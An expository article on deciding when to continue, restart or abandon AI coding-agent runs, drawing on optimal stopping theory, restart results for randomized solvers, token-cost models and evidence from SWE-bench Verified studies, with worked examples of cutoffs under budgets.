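# When to stop an agent that appears to be making progress

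## The choice between continuing, restarting and giving up

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop to work on a task over many steps, such as fixing a software bug. Agents often fail, and a failing run can go on for hours before anyone notices. Whoever pays for the work must therefore decide during the run whether to let the agent continue, discard its work and start again, or give up on the task. Statisticians began developing a theory of such choices, called optimal stopping, in the 1940s, and computer scientists later worked out when to restart programs whose running time depends on chance. The choice is harder with agents because a run that is going to fail can produce work that looks as sensible as the work of one that is going to succeed.

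### Runs and budgets

A *task* is one problem to solve, and a *run* is one attempt at it, from the agent's first step until it submits an answer, hits a limit or someone stops it. At each step, a program sends the model the task description and everything that has happened so far. The model returns text, usually with a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The program executes the command, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. The *prefix* of a run is its history up to a given moment, and anyone deciding whether to stop the run must decide from the prefix alone.

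Budgets are measured in different units. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on stopping coding agents early, allowed each run 100 steps. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) counts calls to the model and shows the agent a reminder each time it uses another tenth of its allowance. Other budgets are set in tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers bill for. In *OpenCollab* (2026), a framework for teams of coding agents, an agent working alone was allowed 2 million tokens, used 1.3 to 1.4 million on average and took about half an hour. Runs in *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, last 12 to 24 hours and can end mid-task when the money runs out. If a run crashes and the agent resumes, the money already spent still counts against the budget.

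### Why later steps cost more

The program sends the whole history again at every step, so a long run costs more per step than a short one. Suppose each step adds *m* tokens. Step *i* then has *i·m* tokens of input, and *n* steps have

*m*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *m·n*(*n* + 1)/2,

a sum that *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) uses to estimate its own bill. With 1,000 tokens a step, a run of 100 steps leaves a transcript of 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 5 million. The second fifty steps account for three times as many as the first fifty.

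Caching reduces this cost. Providers store the processed form of text the model has already seen and charge less to reuse it. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites price lists on which cached input costs between 0.025 and 0.1 times as much as fresh input. The paper gives the cost of a run as *U* + *cC* + *pO*, where *U*, *C* and *O* are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, and *c* and *p* are the prices of cached input and output relative to fresh input. If every old token in the example comes from the cache at a tenth of the fresh price, the input costs the same as 595,000 fresh tokens instead of 5 million. The total still grows with the square of the number of steps, but more slowly.

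*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 99.3% of input tokens in one company's use of a coding agent came from the cache, which cut the cost by 88.6%. Even with the cache discount, re-reading history was the largest cost in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), at 59.5% of the estimated total across 4,265 sessions from 43 developers. The median step re-read about 119,000 tokens, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. An agent program that nears the model's limit can replace the history with a summary, which limits how much is re-read, but this happened in fewer than one session in ten.

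So the next step of a long run costs more than the next step of a fresh one, which counts a little in favor of restarting. A figure in tokens is also ambiguous unless the reader knows whether it includes tokens the model processes again at each step. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts each token of the transcript once and studies caps of around 75,000. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts tokens every time the model processes them and reports totals in the millions.

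### The benchmark behind most of the evidence

Much of the evidence on stopping agents comes from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes it as a set of 500 real software issues, screened by professional developers and drawn from a benchmark built on 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the code, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch counts as resolving the issue if it passes tests that the agent cannot see.

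The benchmark has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. All the frontier models in its contamination check could also reproduce some problem details or solutions from memory. Memorized solutions probably matter less for comparing two stopping rules on the same model than for ranking models. The faulty tests are a bigger worry here because, if a task's tests reject correct patches, its runs count as failures however well the agent worked, and restarting will seldom help.

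### Optimal stopping and Las Vegas algorithms

Optimal stopping is the part of probability theory that studies when to act on observations that arrive one at a time. Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines such a problem by a sequence of random observations, whose joint distribution is known in advance, and a reward for stopping after each one. After every observation, the decision-maker either takes the reward or continues, based only on the observations so far.

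Selling a house is a standard example. Offers arrive daily, and each day of waiting costs *c*, so a seller who accepts an offer of *x* on day *n* ends up with *x* − *nc*. By then the seller has paid *nc* whether or not they accept, so it doesn't affect which choice is better. The seller only needs to compare today's offer with the offer they can expect by waiting, minus the cost of the extra days.

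Another of Ferguson's examples is closer to restarting an agent. A doctor treats patients one after another with a new treatment whose cure rate is uncertain, and can switch at any point to a standard treatment whose cure rate is known. A fresh run is like the standard treatment if earlier runs have shown how often the agent solves the task. But switching to a fresh run is less final, because one soon has to decide whether to stop that run too.

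The idea of restarting comes from the study of Las Vegas algorithms, which are randomized programs whose answers are always correct but whose running time is random. An attempt that makes unlucky choices early on may take extremely long to finish, while a new attempt with new choices may finish quickly. Tim Vieira's Graduate Descent tutorial *The restart acceleration trick* uses a short loop that runs the program up to a time limit, returns the answer if there is one, and otherwise starts again.

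An agent resembles such a program because the model samples its text at random, so two runs of the same task take different paths. But an agent can also end with a wrong answer. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a coding agent 1,200 times on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It produced a correct patch in 68% of runs and reached the step limit in only 8%, so at least three quarters of the failures ended before the limit. The results for Las Vegas algorithms carry over directly only where someone has a reliable way to check the answer, such as a good set of tests, because otherwise a wrong answer looks like a finished job.

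### The decision rule

No option recovers the money and tokens already spent. They are a *sunk cost* and should not count as a reason to go on or to quit. The choice should depend on what each option can still achieve and how much more it will cost.

Shen and colleagues give the two main quantities an exact form. Take a task *x* with a budget *B*, of which a run has used *t*, leaving the history *h*. The *continuation value* V(*h*) is the probability that the run succeeds if it goes on from *h* with the remaining budget *B* − *t*. The *restart value* R(*x*, *B* − *t*) is the probability that a fresh run of the same task succeeds within that same remaining budget. The fresh run is a *cold restart*: it receives nothing from the run it replaces. Shen and colleagues restart when R exceeds V by a chosen margin. Giving up brings no solution and costs nothing more. If a solution is worth *W*, the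 full rule is to work out

- *W* × V, minus the expected cost of continuing,
- *W* × R, minus the expected cost of the fresh run,
- zero, for giving up,

and take the largest. Where budget may be left over after an attempt, the value of whatever one would do next with it belongs in the sum too.

Past token use still matters because it affects what continuing and restarting can each achieve. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an agent that has used 20,000 tokens of a 75,000-token budget. A replacement would have only 55,000 and would have to explore the code again. If the original run would have succeeded, stopping it is a *false abort*, and the replacement also has to make up for that lost success.

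### Activity and progress

None of these values appears in a transcript, which shows only activity such as opening files, changing code and running tests. For deciding when to stop, progress means a rise in the continuation value. An agent may carefully edit the wrong function while its chances of success fall, or improve them a great deal by reading a single relevant file.

In Srinivasan and colleagues' main collection of runs, 87.51% of those still going at 20,000 tokens had already run tests, and 32.80% had edited code. Yet when their models used counts of such actions to compare a successful and a failed run of the same task, they identified the successful one only about half the time, as expected by chance.

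Higher spending is not a reliable sign of progress either. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and sorted the four runs of each task by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off, while the more expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. The extra steps did not necessarily do harm, since a run may be long because it had already gone wrong. The models also generally used more tokens on the tasks that all of them failed than on the tasks that all of them solved, by up to about 2 million. Bai and colleagues suspect that models cannot reliably recognize a hopeless task and stop. If so, someone outside the run has to decide when to end it.

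### Two agents that look alike

Two invented agents show why even a good estimate of a run's chances is not enough to decide whether to continue, restart or give up. The example measures cost in tokens, all at the same price, and ignores the way cost grows as the history gets longer. A reliable check detects success immediately, and a run that will never succeed keeps using tokens until someone stops it. Both agents have worked for 20,000 tokens without finishing.

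| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at 20k tokens | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Succeeds later | 0.6, at 60k | 0.3, at 200k |
| Never succeeds | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success if left alone, once unfinished at 20k | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Expected further cost, continuing first | 67k | 196k |
| Expected further cost, restarting now | 80k | 40k |

The two runs have nearly the same chance of succeeding if left alone, about 0.67 for A (0.6 out of the 0.9 that remains after the early successes) and 0.6 for B (0.3 out of 0.5). If the task must get done, however many runs it takes, restarting takes an average of 80k tokens for A and 40k for B when each fresh run has the best cutoff (see "Setting a cutoff from past runs"). Continuing A takes 40k tokens to reach the 60k mark and, in the one case in three where that fails, another 80k to restart. The average is 40 + 80/3, or about 67k, which is less than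 80k, so A should continue. Continuing B takes 180k and then, with probability 0.4, another 40k, for an average of 196k, so B should restart.

A fixed budget of 75k leads to the same choices. With 55k left, A's continuation value is 0.67 and its restart value is only 0.1, because a fresh run could not reach the 60k mark. B's continuation value is zero and its restart value is 0.5. But comparing only these two probabilities can be misleading. If A had 60k left, its restart value would be 0.70, just above the 0.67 for continuing. However, the old run needs only 40k, which leaves 20k for a short fresh attempt if it fails. That raises the total chance of success to 0.70 as well, and uses about 47k tokens on average, compared with 56k for restarting immediately.

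The examples also show how sunk costs can confuse people. Suppose someone has wrongly let B run to 180k tokens. That mistake is no reason to restart, because success, if it comes, is only 20k away. Continuing takes 36k on average, and restarting still takes 40k. Or suppose a solution from A is worth 70k tokens to its owner. Starting A was a mistake, since a solution takes 80k on average. But at 20k, another 40k gives a two-in-three chance of a solution worth 70k, so the owner should continue. If A is still unfinished at 60k, the owner should give up.

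## How long runs take, and when a restart can help

The example of agents A and B assumed known run lengths. A real agent's run lengths have to be estimated from past runs, and whether restarting can save anything depends on how those lengths are distributed.

### Describing run lengths

Let *T* be the length of a run at the moment it succeeds, in steps, tokens or any other unit. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a framework for judging programs that decide when to restart an agent, defines *T* as the first model call after which the work passes an outside check. A run that never succeeds has an infinite *T*. Three functions describe how *T* varies from run to run:

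- The *survival curve* S(*t*) is the share of runs that have not succeeded by length *t*.
- The *hazard rate* is the chance that a run succeeds in the next moment, given that it has not succeeded yet.
- The *expected remaining time* m(*t*) is how much longer a run that is unfinished at *t* needs on average. It equals the area under the survival curve beyond *t*, divided by S(*t*).

Past runs seldom give the survival curve directly, because budget limits stop some of them before they finish. Statisticians call such runs censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimate counts each censored run up to the point where it was stopped. At each length where a run succeeded, it calculates the fraction of the runs still going that did not succeed, then multiplies these fractions together.

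Suppose five of ten runs of one task succeeded, at 10k, 20k, 20k, 40k and 70k tokens, and limits stopped the other five at 30k, 30k, 50k, 80k and 80k.

| Length | Runs still going | Successes | Estimated share unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10k | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 20k | 9 | 2 | 0.90 × 7/9 = 0.70 |
| 40k | 5 | 1 | 0.70 × 4/5 = 0.56 |
| 70k | 3 | 1 | 0.56 × 2/3 = 0.37 |

By this estimate, 63% of runs would succeed within 70k tokens if nobody stopped them sooner. A plain count gives five out of ten. Averaging only the successful runs gives 32k tokens, which is too low because long runs are the most likely to hit a limit. The true average is unknown because the data doesn't cover lengths beyond 80k.

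The method works only if the limits had nothing to do with how the runs were going. If an operator stopped the runs that looked hopeless, the estimate is too optimistic. It is also too optimistic if runs that submitted wrong answers are treated as cut off. Those runs can no longer succeed, so they should stay in the count of unfinished runs at every later length. If one of the runs that ended at 30k had submitted a wrong patch, counting it this way would lower the estimate for 70k from 63% to 56%.

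### The exact test

Suppose that fresh runs are independent and follow the same distribution, and that a reliable check recognizes success. A fresh run takes E[*T*] on average, and a run still unfinished at length *t* needs another m(*t*) on average. Restarting reduces the expected total if and only if m(*t*) is greater than E[*T*] at some length *t*. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) credits this condition to van Moorsel and Wolter.

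The proof takes a few lines. Let *C* be the expected total when every run stops at a cutoff *t*. Each run uses E[min(*T*, *t*)] on average, and with probability S(*t*) the whole process begins again, so

*C* = E[min(*T*, *t*)] + S(*t*) × *C*.

Without a cutoff, an unfinished run simply goes on, so

E[*T*] = E[min(*T*, *t*)] + S(*t*) × m(*t*).

Combining the two equations gives the saving:

E[*T*] − *C* = (m(*t*) − E[*T*]) × S(*t*) / (1 − S(*t*)).

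A restart saves time exactly when the current run has more time left than a fresh run would take. The table applies this to three distributions of run length, each with an average of 40k tokens.

| Hazard | Run lengths | Expected remaining time at 20k | Expected total with a cutoff at 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Exponential, averaging 40k | 40k | 40k |
| Rising | Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80k | 30k | 70k |
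| Falling | Half of runs average 10k and half 70k, each half with a constant hazard | 61k | 23k |

If the hazard is constant, past failures do not change the chance of success at the next step, so restarting has no effect. If the hazard rises, a restart loses real progress. If it falls, a run that has lasted 20k tokens is probably one of the slow ones, and a fresh run has an even chance of being fast.

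If some runs never succeed, as with both A and B, the average length is infinite and, as Lorenz notes, there is always a cutoff that helps. But the choice of cutoff still matters. Stopping A's runs at 60k gives an expected total of 80k per solution, whereas stopping them at 20k gives 200k.

Agents usually fail by submitting a wrong answer rather than by running forever, so the test for restarting has to compare tokens per success. Suppose a fresh run uses 50k tokens on average and succeeds 60% of the time, which comes to 83k tokens per success. If the current run is expected to use another 20k tokens and has a 20% chance of success, that comes to 100k per success, so restarting saves tokens. If its chance were 40%, the figure would be 50k and the run should continue.

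### Two quick checks

Lorenz gives a shortcut that needs only the median and mean run times. If the mean is more than twice the median, restarts help. If we stop every run at the median, half of the runs succeed, so a success takes two runs on average. Each run lasts no longer than the median, so the average total time is at most twice the median, which is less than the mean.

Another check uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation σ of the run lengths divided by their mean μ. *Mean-performance of sharp restart I* (2020) proves that some fixed cutoff helps if this ratio is above 1 and that some fixed cutoff does harm if it is below 1. If runs follow one another endlessly and you look in at a random moment, the run in progress has an average of E[*T*²]/(2μ) left, according to *Optimal stochastic restart renders fluctuations in first passage times universal* (2015).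 This equals (σ² + μ²)/(2μ), which is greater than μ exactly when σ is greater than μ. If the average remaining time is greater than μ, it must also be greater than μ for runs that have reached some particular length, as the exact test requires.

The reverse does not hold, because the average remaining time can be low even when the remaining time at one length is high. Suppose 90% of runs take exactly 10k tokens and 10% take 40k. The mean is 13k and the standard deviation is 9k, a ratio of only 0.69. A run that is unfinished just after 10k needs another 30k, so restarting every unfinished run at 10k lowers the expected total from 13k to 11.1k. Lorenz proves that some cutoff also helps whenever the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve, however narrow, although the gain is tiny when the curve is narrow. In *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, Lorenz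 and Wörz (2022) extended the result to all long-tailed distributions, in which a run that has lasted long enough is almost certain to last any given amount longer.

### Heavy tails in combinatorial search

The best evidence for large gains from restarting comes from solvers for scheduling and similar puzzles. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) reported heavy-tailed run lengths in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, and believed they were the first to find them in a purely computational setting. A fuller study, *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000), covered backtracking solvers, which build a solution one choice at a time and undo earlier choices when they reach a contradiction. The problems included school timetables, delivery planning and partly filled Latin squares, which are grids where each symbol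 must appear once in every row and column.

The original solvers were deterministic. Gomes and colleagues made them choose at random among options that the solver's scoring rule rated equal, or within a set percentage of the best. They could then run a solver 10,000 times on the same problem and get different runs. On one Latin square with 11 rows, half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetable, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5% were unfinished after a million. For the Latin square, the average run length did not stabilize, no matter how many runs they included.

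These lengths follow a power law, in which the chance that a run lasts longer than *x* is roughly *Cx*^(−α) for large *x*. A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite, and if it is 1 or below, the mean is infinite too. To estimate α, Gomes and colleagues used roughly the longest 30% of each sample. They had capped most runs at a million backtracks, so they adjusted the standard formula to treat each capped run as if it were as long as the longest finished one. The estimates were 0.10 for a problem in code optimization, 0.22 for the timetable, 0.15 to 0.47 for the Latin squares, and 0.36 or 0.67 for delivery planning, depending on the solver. Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998), in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, found 0.7 for a 12-team sports schedule. A search through finitely many possibilities cannot have an infinite mean length,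 but on problems of this size the limit is too large to matter in practice.

Restarts removed the tail of very long runs. If each run stops at a cutoff *c*, the total length exceeds *s* only if every run that reached the cutoff by then has failed. A single run fails with probability P(*T* > *c*), so the probability that the total exceeds *s* is at most P(*T* > *c*) raised to the number of full runs that fit into *s*, which falls exponentially as *s* grows. On a Latin square with 20 rows, about 70% of runs without restarts were unfinished after 300 backtracks. Restarting every 4 backtracks reduced this to about 0.01%. A delivery problem that took the deterministic solver 108 minutes took 95 seconds on average with randomization and restarts, and a circuit-design problem that the deterministic solver had not solved in 24 hours took 165 seconds.

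### Why early mistakes make runs so long

Gomes and colleagues attribute the long runs to wrong choices near the start. In many of these problems, a few critical variables largely determine the rest. If an unlucky early choice rules out a solution, the solver may try an exponential number of ways to set the remaining variables before it revisits that choice.

A simple calculation shows how this produces a power law. Suppose the solver gets caught in a dead branch of depth *d* or more with probability 1/2^*d*, and that searching a dead branch of depth *d* takes 4^*d* steps. The chance of wasting at least *x* = 4^*d* steps is then 1/2^*d*, or 1/√*x*. Deeper traps are exponentially rarer but take exponentially longer to search, so the distribution of wasted steps has a tail with α = 0.5.

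Montanari and Zecchina reached a similar conclusion in *Boosting search by rare events*, using methods from statistical physics. They analyzed a search for a small set of nodes that touches every link in a network. After a wrong early choice, the rest of the problem usually has no solution, and correcting the mistake may take exponentially long. Restarts work by giving the solver many chances at a rare run in which the rest of the problem can still be solved.

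The difference between the two solvers on the delivery problem supports this explanation. The solver with the lighter tail (exponent 0.67) analyzes each contradiction and can jump back directly to a choice that caused it. A solver that can undo its early mistakes needs restarts less, and the same is probably true of an agent.

### Lucky runs, and problems where restarts fail

Restarting can also help when nearly all runs are long, provided that a few are short. Feng, Gomes and Selman (2022), in *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks*, found this in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze. They ran a search guided by a neural network 200 times on each puzzle, randomly switching off some of the network's units to make the runs differ. On some hard puzzles, more than 90% of the runs reached their limit of 300,000 positions without success, but the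 few that succeeded did so quickly, a pattern the paper calls a left heavy tail.

Their explanation again involves a few critical choices, and they assume the number of these choices grows only with the logarithm of the puzzle's size *n*. If the network gets each one right with a fixed probability *p*, it gets all *k* log *n* right with probability *p*^(*k* log *n*), which equals 1/*n* to a fixed power. As puzzles grow, a single run almost certainly takes exponential time, but the expected total time with restarts grows only polynomially.

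Whether restarts help also depends on the size of the budget. Across the test puzzles, one long run solved more than several short ones when the budget was small. Two runs with half the budget each overtook one long run at around 2,000 positions, and five runs overtook two at around 5,000. Most puzzles had neither kind of heavy tail. Feng and colleagues found that even the best cutoff saved almost nothing on puzzles with exponential tails.

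Other solvers also gain little from restarts. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail on a block-stacking problem, where randomization and restarts only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23. They also found none in a solver that starts from a complete guess and keeps changing it. Lorenz and Nickerl (2019), in *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, ran a solver of that kind 300 times on each of 1,632 logic formulas to measure how much restarts could help. Even with the best cutoff for each formula, chosen after seeing all its run lengths, the average speedup was only 1.39×.

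Restarts did harm in the Market Split problem, where the task is to assign zero or one to each variable so that several weighted sums all hit their exact targets. Pesant, Quimper and Zanarini (2014), in *Counting-Based Search*, tried four rules for guiding a backtracking search on ten instances. All four did worse with restarts, even though the experimenters had tuned the scale of the cutoffs for each rule and problem. They do not explain the result. One plausible reason is that a systematic search rules out possibilities as it goes. If early mistakes seldom trap it, then the longer it runs, the more likely it is to finish soon, and every restart discards that progress.

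### The trap of pooling easy and hard tasks

A falling hazard justifies restarting only if it comes from luck that a fresh run can change. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with runs averaging 10k tokens, and half are hard, with runs averaging 70k. If the hazard within each task is constant, restarting makes no difference on any task.

Pooling all the run lengths gives the same falling-hazard distribution as in the earlier table. The pooled hazard falls from 5.7% per thousand tokens at the start to 2.7% at 20k and 1.5% at 60k, because the easy tasks finish first and leave the hard ones. Someone who applies the exact test to the pooled lengths will expect a cutoff at 20k to reduce average token use from 40k to 23k. It will stay at 40k, because a restart here repeats the same hard task, whereas a fresh run in the earlier example had an even chance of being fast.

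In practice the cutoff would increase token use, because a fresh agent has to read the code again before it can solve anything. If reading the code takes 5k tokens on top of the lengths above, a hard task uses 75k tokens on average without restarts and 96k with a cutoff at 20k.

Gomes and colleagues concentrated on repeated runs of single problems to separate the luck of the search from differences between problems. Two runs per task are enough for a rough check, which measures how long the second run took, from its own start, on tasks whose first run was unfinished at 20k. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the second run takes 61k on average, the same as the first run still needed. If run lengths differed only by luck, it would take 40k. Pooling also distorts the scores of programs that predict failure, for reasons given in "Whether a signal reads the run or only the task".

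### What is known about agents

Agent run lengths look heavy-tailed when runs from many tasks are pooled. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares 90 combinations of models, agent programs and benchmarks, and mean token use was higher than the median in 89 of them. In three that it highlights, the mean was about seven to twelve times the median. For a Qwen model running in an agent program called Pi on software tasks, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of all tokens, and failed runs accounted for nearly all of them. A mean that far above the median would easily pass Lorenz's shortcut if the runs were all attempts at one task, but they come from many tasks, so a few very hard ones could produce the same figures.

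In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. When they compared each agent's runs across tasks, failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. The result reversed when they compared different agents on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

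Both results are distorted. Every agent took more steps on harder tasks, where it also failed more often, so its failures would tend to be longer even if length had no effect on success. Within one task, the agents that succeed may be more capable ones that also work longer. Neither comparison shows whether a given agent at step 40 of a given task would do better to restart. Testing that would take repeated runs by the same agent on the same task, and the data contain only one run for each agent and task. But the reversal is reason enough not to set a cutoff just because an agent's failed runs are longer on average.

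Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest watching how a run begins instead, because agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks. But the six agents they examined closely began the same way however complex the task was. How a run begins may therefore help identify a weak agent, but not tell its good runs from its bad ones.

Studies that repeat the same task find a smaller spread. In the study by Bai and colleagues, each model ran each task four times, and the most expensive run generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. With a constant hazard, the longest of four runs would average about eight times the shortest. A factor of two suggests a coefficient of variation of roughly 0.3, far below the level at which the spread alone justifies restarting. The number of steps probably varied even less, because the costs include re-reading the history and so grow faster than the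 number of steps. But the costs cover each run until the agent stopped, whether or not it had solved the task, so they don't measure the time to success. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, puts the variation between runs of the same task in that study at up to 30-fold.

Nobody appears to have fitted a tail to repeated runs of an agent on a single task, so we don't know whether agents have the heavy tails found in solvers. Four runs per task are far too few to tell. Even with 300 runs per formula, Lorenz and Nickerl often could not determine the type of distribution. For more than half of the formulas, all three standard types they tried passed the test of fit, although these types can lead to opposite decisions about whether to restart.

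## Setting a cutoff from past runs

When restarts help and the distribution of run lengths for a task is known, a formula gives the best cutoff, which is how long to let each run go before restarting. The formula has to be changed if the budget is limited or the past runs come from other tasks.

### The expected cost of a cutoff

Let F(*t*) = 1 − S(*t*) be the chance that a run succeeds by length *t*. If every run stops at the cutoff *t*, the expected total satisfies *C*(*t*) = E[min(*T*, *t*)] + S(*t*) × *C*(*t*), as in the proof of the exact test. Solving for *C*(*t*) gives

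*C*(*t*) = E[min(*T*, *t*)] / F(*t*).

The average number of tokens per solution is the average number of tokens per run divided by the chance that a run succeeds. With a 60k cutoff, one in ten of agent A's runs uses 20k tokens and the rest use 60k, for an average of 56k. Since 70% of all runs succeed, a solution takes an average of 56k / 0.7 = 80k tokens.

| Agent | Cutoff | Average use per run | Chance of success per run | Expected total |
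|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20k | 20k | 0.1 | 200k |
| A | 60k | 56k | 0.7 | 80k |
| B | 20k | 20k | 0.5 | 40k |
| B | 200k | 110k | 0.8 | 137.5k |

No other cutoffs are worth considering for these agents. A cutoff of 40k, for example, uses more tokens than one of 20k and adds no successes.

A rougher version, *t*/F(*t*), treats every run as if it used its full cutoff, so it requires only a count of successes. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) proves that its lowest value is within a constant factor of the true minimum. It gives 200k and 86k for A, and 40k and 250k for B, so it leads to the same choices.

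If some runs end in wrong answers, the cost formula gives the tokens per success described earlier, with F(*t*) counting only correct answers.

### Why one cutoff is enough

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that varying the cutoff, for example by allowing each new run more time than the last, cannot lower the expected total time if the distribution is known and the runs are independent. In Ashur and Har-Peled's short version of the argument, a failed run provides no new information, so the cutoff that was best for the first run is also best for the second.

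A slightly longer proof covers more complicated plans. Let *C*\* be the lowest value of *C*(*t*). Then for every cutoff *t*,

E[min(*T*, *t*)] ≥ *C*\* × F(*t*).

For any list of cutoffs *t*₁, *t*₂, and so on, let *q*ᵢ be the probability that all the runs before run *i* fail, so that run *i* takes place. The expected total is the sum of *q*ᵢ × E[min(*T*, *t*ᵢ)], which is at least *C*\* times the sum of *q*ᵢ × F(*t*ᵢ). The second sum is the probability that some run eventually succeeds, which is 1 for any plan that continues until it has a solution. So no list can have an expected total below *C*\*, and repeating the best cutoff gives exactly *C*\*.

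The same reasoning applies to pausing a run and returning to it later, or to working on several runs at once, as long as resource use is measured in tokens rather than hours.

### The hazard rule

If run lengths vary smoothly, there is a simple way to tell when a run has reached the best cutoff. Suppose we extend the cutoff from *t* by a small amount *d*. A share S(*t*) of runs are still going, so the extension uses S(*t*) × *d* more tokens per run on average. It adds S(*t*) × h(*t*) × *d* to the chance of success, where h(*t*) is the hazard rate. The extra successes therefore cost 1/h(*t*) tokens each. Extending the cutoff lowers the expected total if that is less than *C*(*t*) and raises it if it is more. At the best cutoff the two are equal, so

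h(*t*\*) = 1/*C*\*.

A run should stop when its hazard, the chance that it finishes in the next token, falls below one divided by the expected number of tokens per solution under the best cutoff. If that number is 80k, a run should continue while its chance of finishing in the next thousand tokens is above 1.25%.

The rule can go wrong if the hazard falls and later rises again. Graduate Descent notes that the curve of expected token use may have several low points, and the equation can hold at any of them. Agent A has no chance of finishing between 20k and 60k, so applying the rule literally would stop it at 20k. The safe version is to calculate, for every later length, how many more tokens would be used per success by that point. For A at 20k, another 40k tokens bring a two-in-three chance of success, or 60k per success. This is below 80k, so A should continue.

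The time saved by the best cutoff depends on how much run lengths vary. Graduate Descent simulates a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the run lengths follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 2. The best cutoff lowers the average time from 7.4 to 1.4 units, even with a small penalty for each restart. But Lorenz finds the gain is marginal when the standard deviation of the logarithms is below about 0.8.

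Lorenz also proves that the best cutoff scales with the run lengths. If one task's run lengths have the same distribution as another's but doubled, its best cutoff is also twice as long and stops the same share of runs.

### The cost of starting again

Suppose reading the code takes a fresh agent *s* tokens, and let *t* count only the tokens after that. The expected total becomes

*C*(*t*) = (*s* + E[min(*T*, *t*)]) / F(*t*).

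The hazard rule keeps the same form, but *C*\* is now larger, so the hazard has to fall further before a restart is worthwhile, and the best cutoff moves later. The table shows this for the earlier falling-hazard example, in which half of the runs average 10k tokens and half average 70k.

| Set-up cost per run | Best cutoff | Expected total | Expected total without restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | As short as possible | 17.5k | 40k |
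| 1k | 8k | 23k | 41k |
| 5k | 17k | 32k | 45k |
| 20k | 37k | 57k | 60k |
| 30k or more | None | 70k or more | 70k or more |

The first row gives an absurd result for an agent. Restarting there uses no tokens and the hazard falls from the start, so the best plan is to abandon each run almost immediately. Even a small amount of set-up rules this out. When set-up takes 30k tokens, a fresh run takes 70k on average, and no unfinished run is expected to need more than that.

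Agent B is much less sensitive. It needs an average of two runs per solution with a cutoff of 20k, and 1.25 with a cutoff of 200k. The longer cutoff saves only 0.75 set-ups per solution, so it uses less in total only when each set-up uses more than 130k.

Set-up costs favor longer cutoffs, but the growing cost of re-reading the history favors shorter ones. Measuring every length in money instead of tokens accounts for both.

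### Cutoffs under a hard cap

The fixed-cutoff theorem assumes that a failed run leaves the operator no worse off than before. With a fixed total budget, each failed run leaves less for the next. If the budget is 75k, a run of A that is left alone succeeds with probability 0.70. Restarting it at 20k leaves 55k, too little for a fresh run to reach the 60k mark, and cuts the total chance of success to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Restarting again at 40k would raise it only to 0.27.

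So the best cutoff depends on the budget that is left. Let P(*b*) be the highest achievable chance of success with *b* tokens left and no run in progress. If the next run stops at *t*, it either succeeds or leaves *b* − *t* tokens, which gives

P(*b*) = the maximum over *t* ≤ *b* of [F(*t*) + S(*t*) × P(*b* − *t*)].

The calculation starts with budgets too small for any run to succeed, where P is zero, and works up to the full budget. Each step uses values that are already known. For A with 60k left, a cutoff of 20k gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.27 and a cutoff of 60k gives 0.70.

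| Budget left | A: best next cutoff | A: chance of success | B: best next cutoff | B: chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20k | 20k | 0.10 | 20k | 0.50 |
| 40k | 20k | 0.19 | 20k | 0.75 |
| 60k | 60k | 0.70 | 20k | 0.88 |
| 80k | 60k | 0.73 | 20k | 0.94 |
| 100k | 60k | 0.76 | 20k | 0.97 |
| 120k | 60k | 0.91 | 20k | 0.98 |

The cap doesn't change the best cutoff for B, because several short runs fit into any of the larger budgets. For A, the best cutoff drops to 20k once a 60k run no longer fits. With a cap of 75k, 15k tokens are useless for A.

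The order of the cutoffs affects how much the runs use on average but not the chance of success, since the plan fails only if every run fails. With 80k left, A can have one run of up to 60k and one of up to 20k. Putting the long run first uses 62k on average, and putting the short run first uses 70k.

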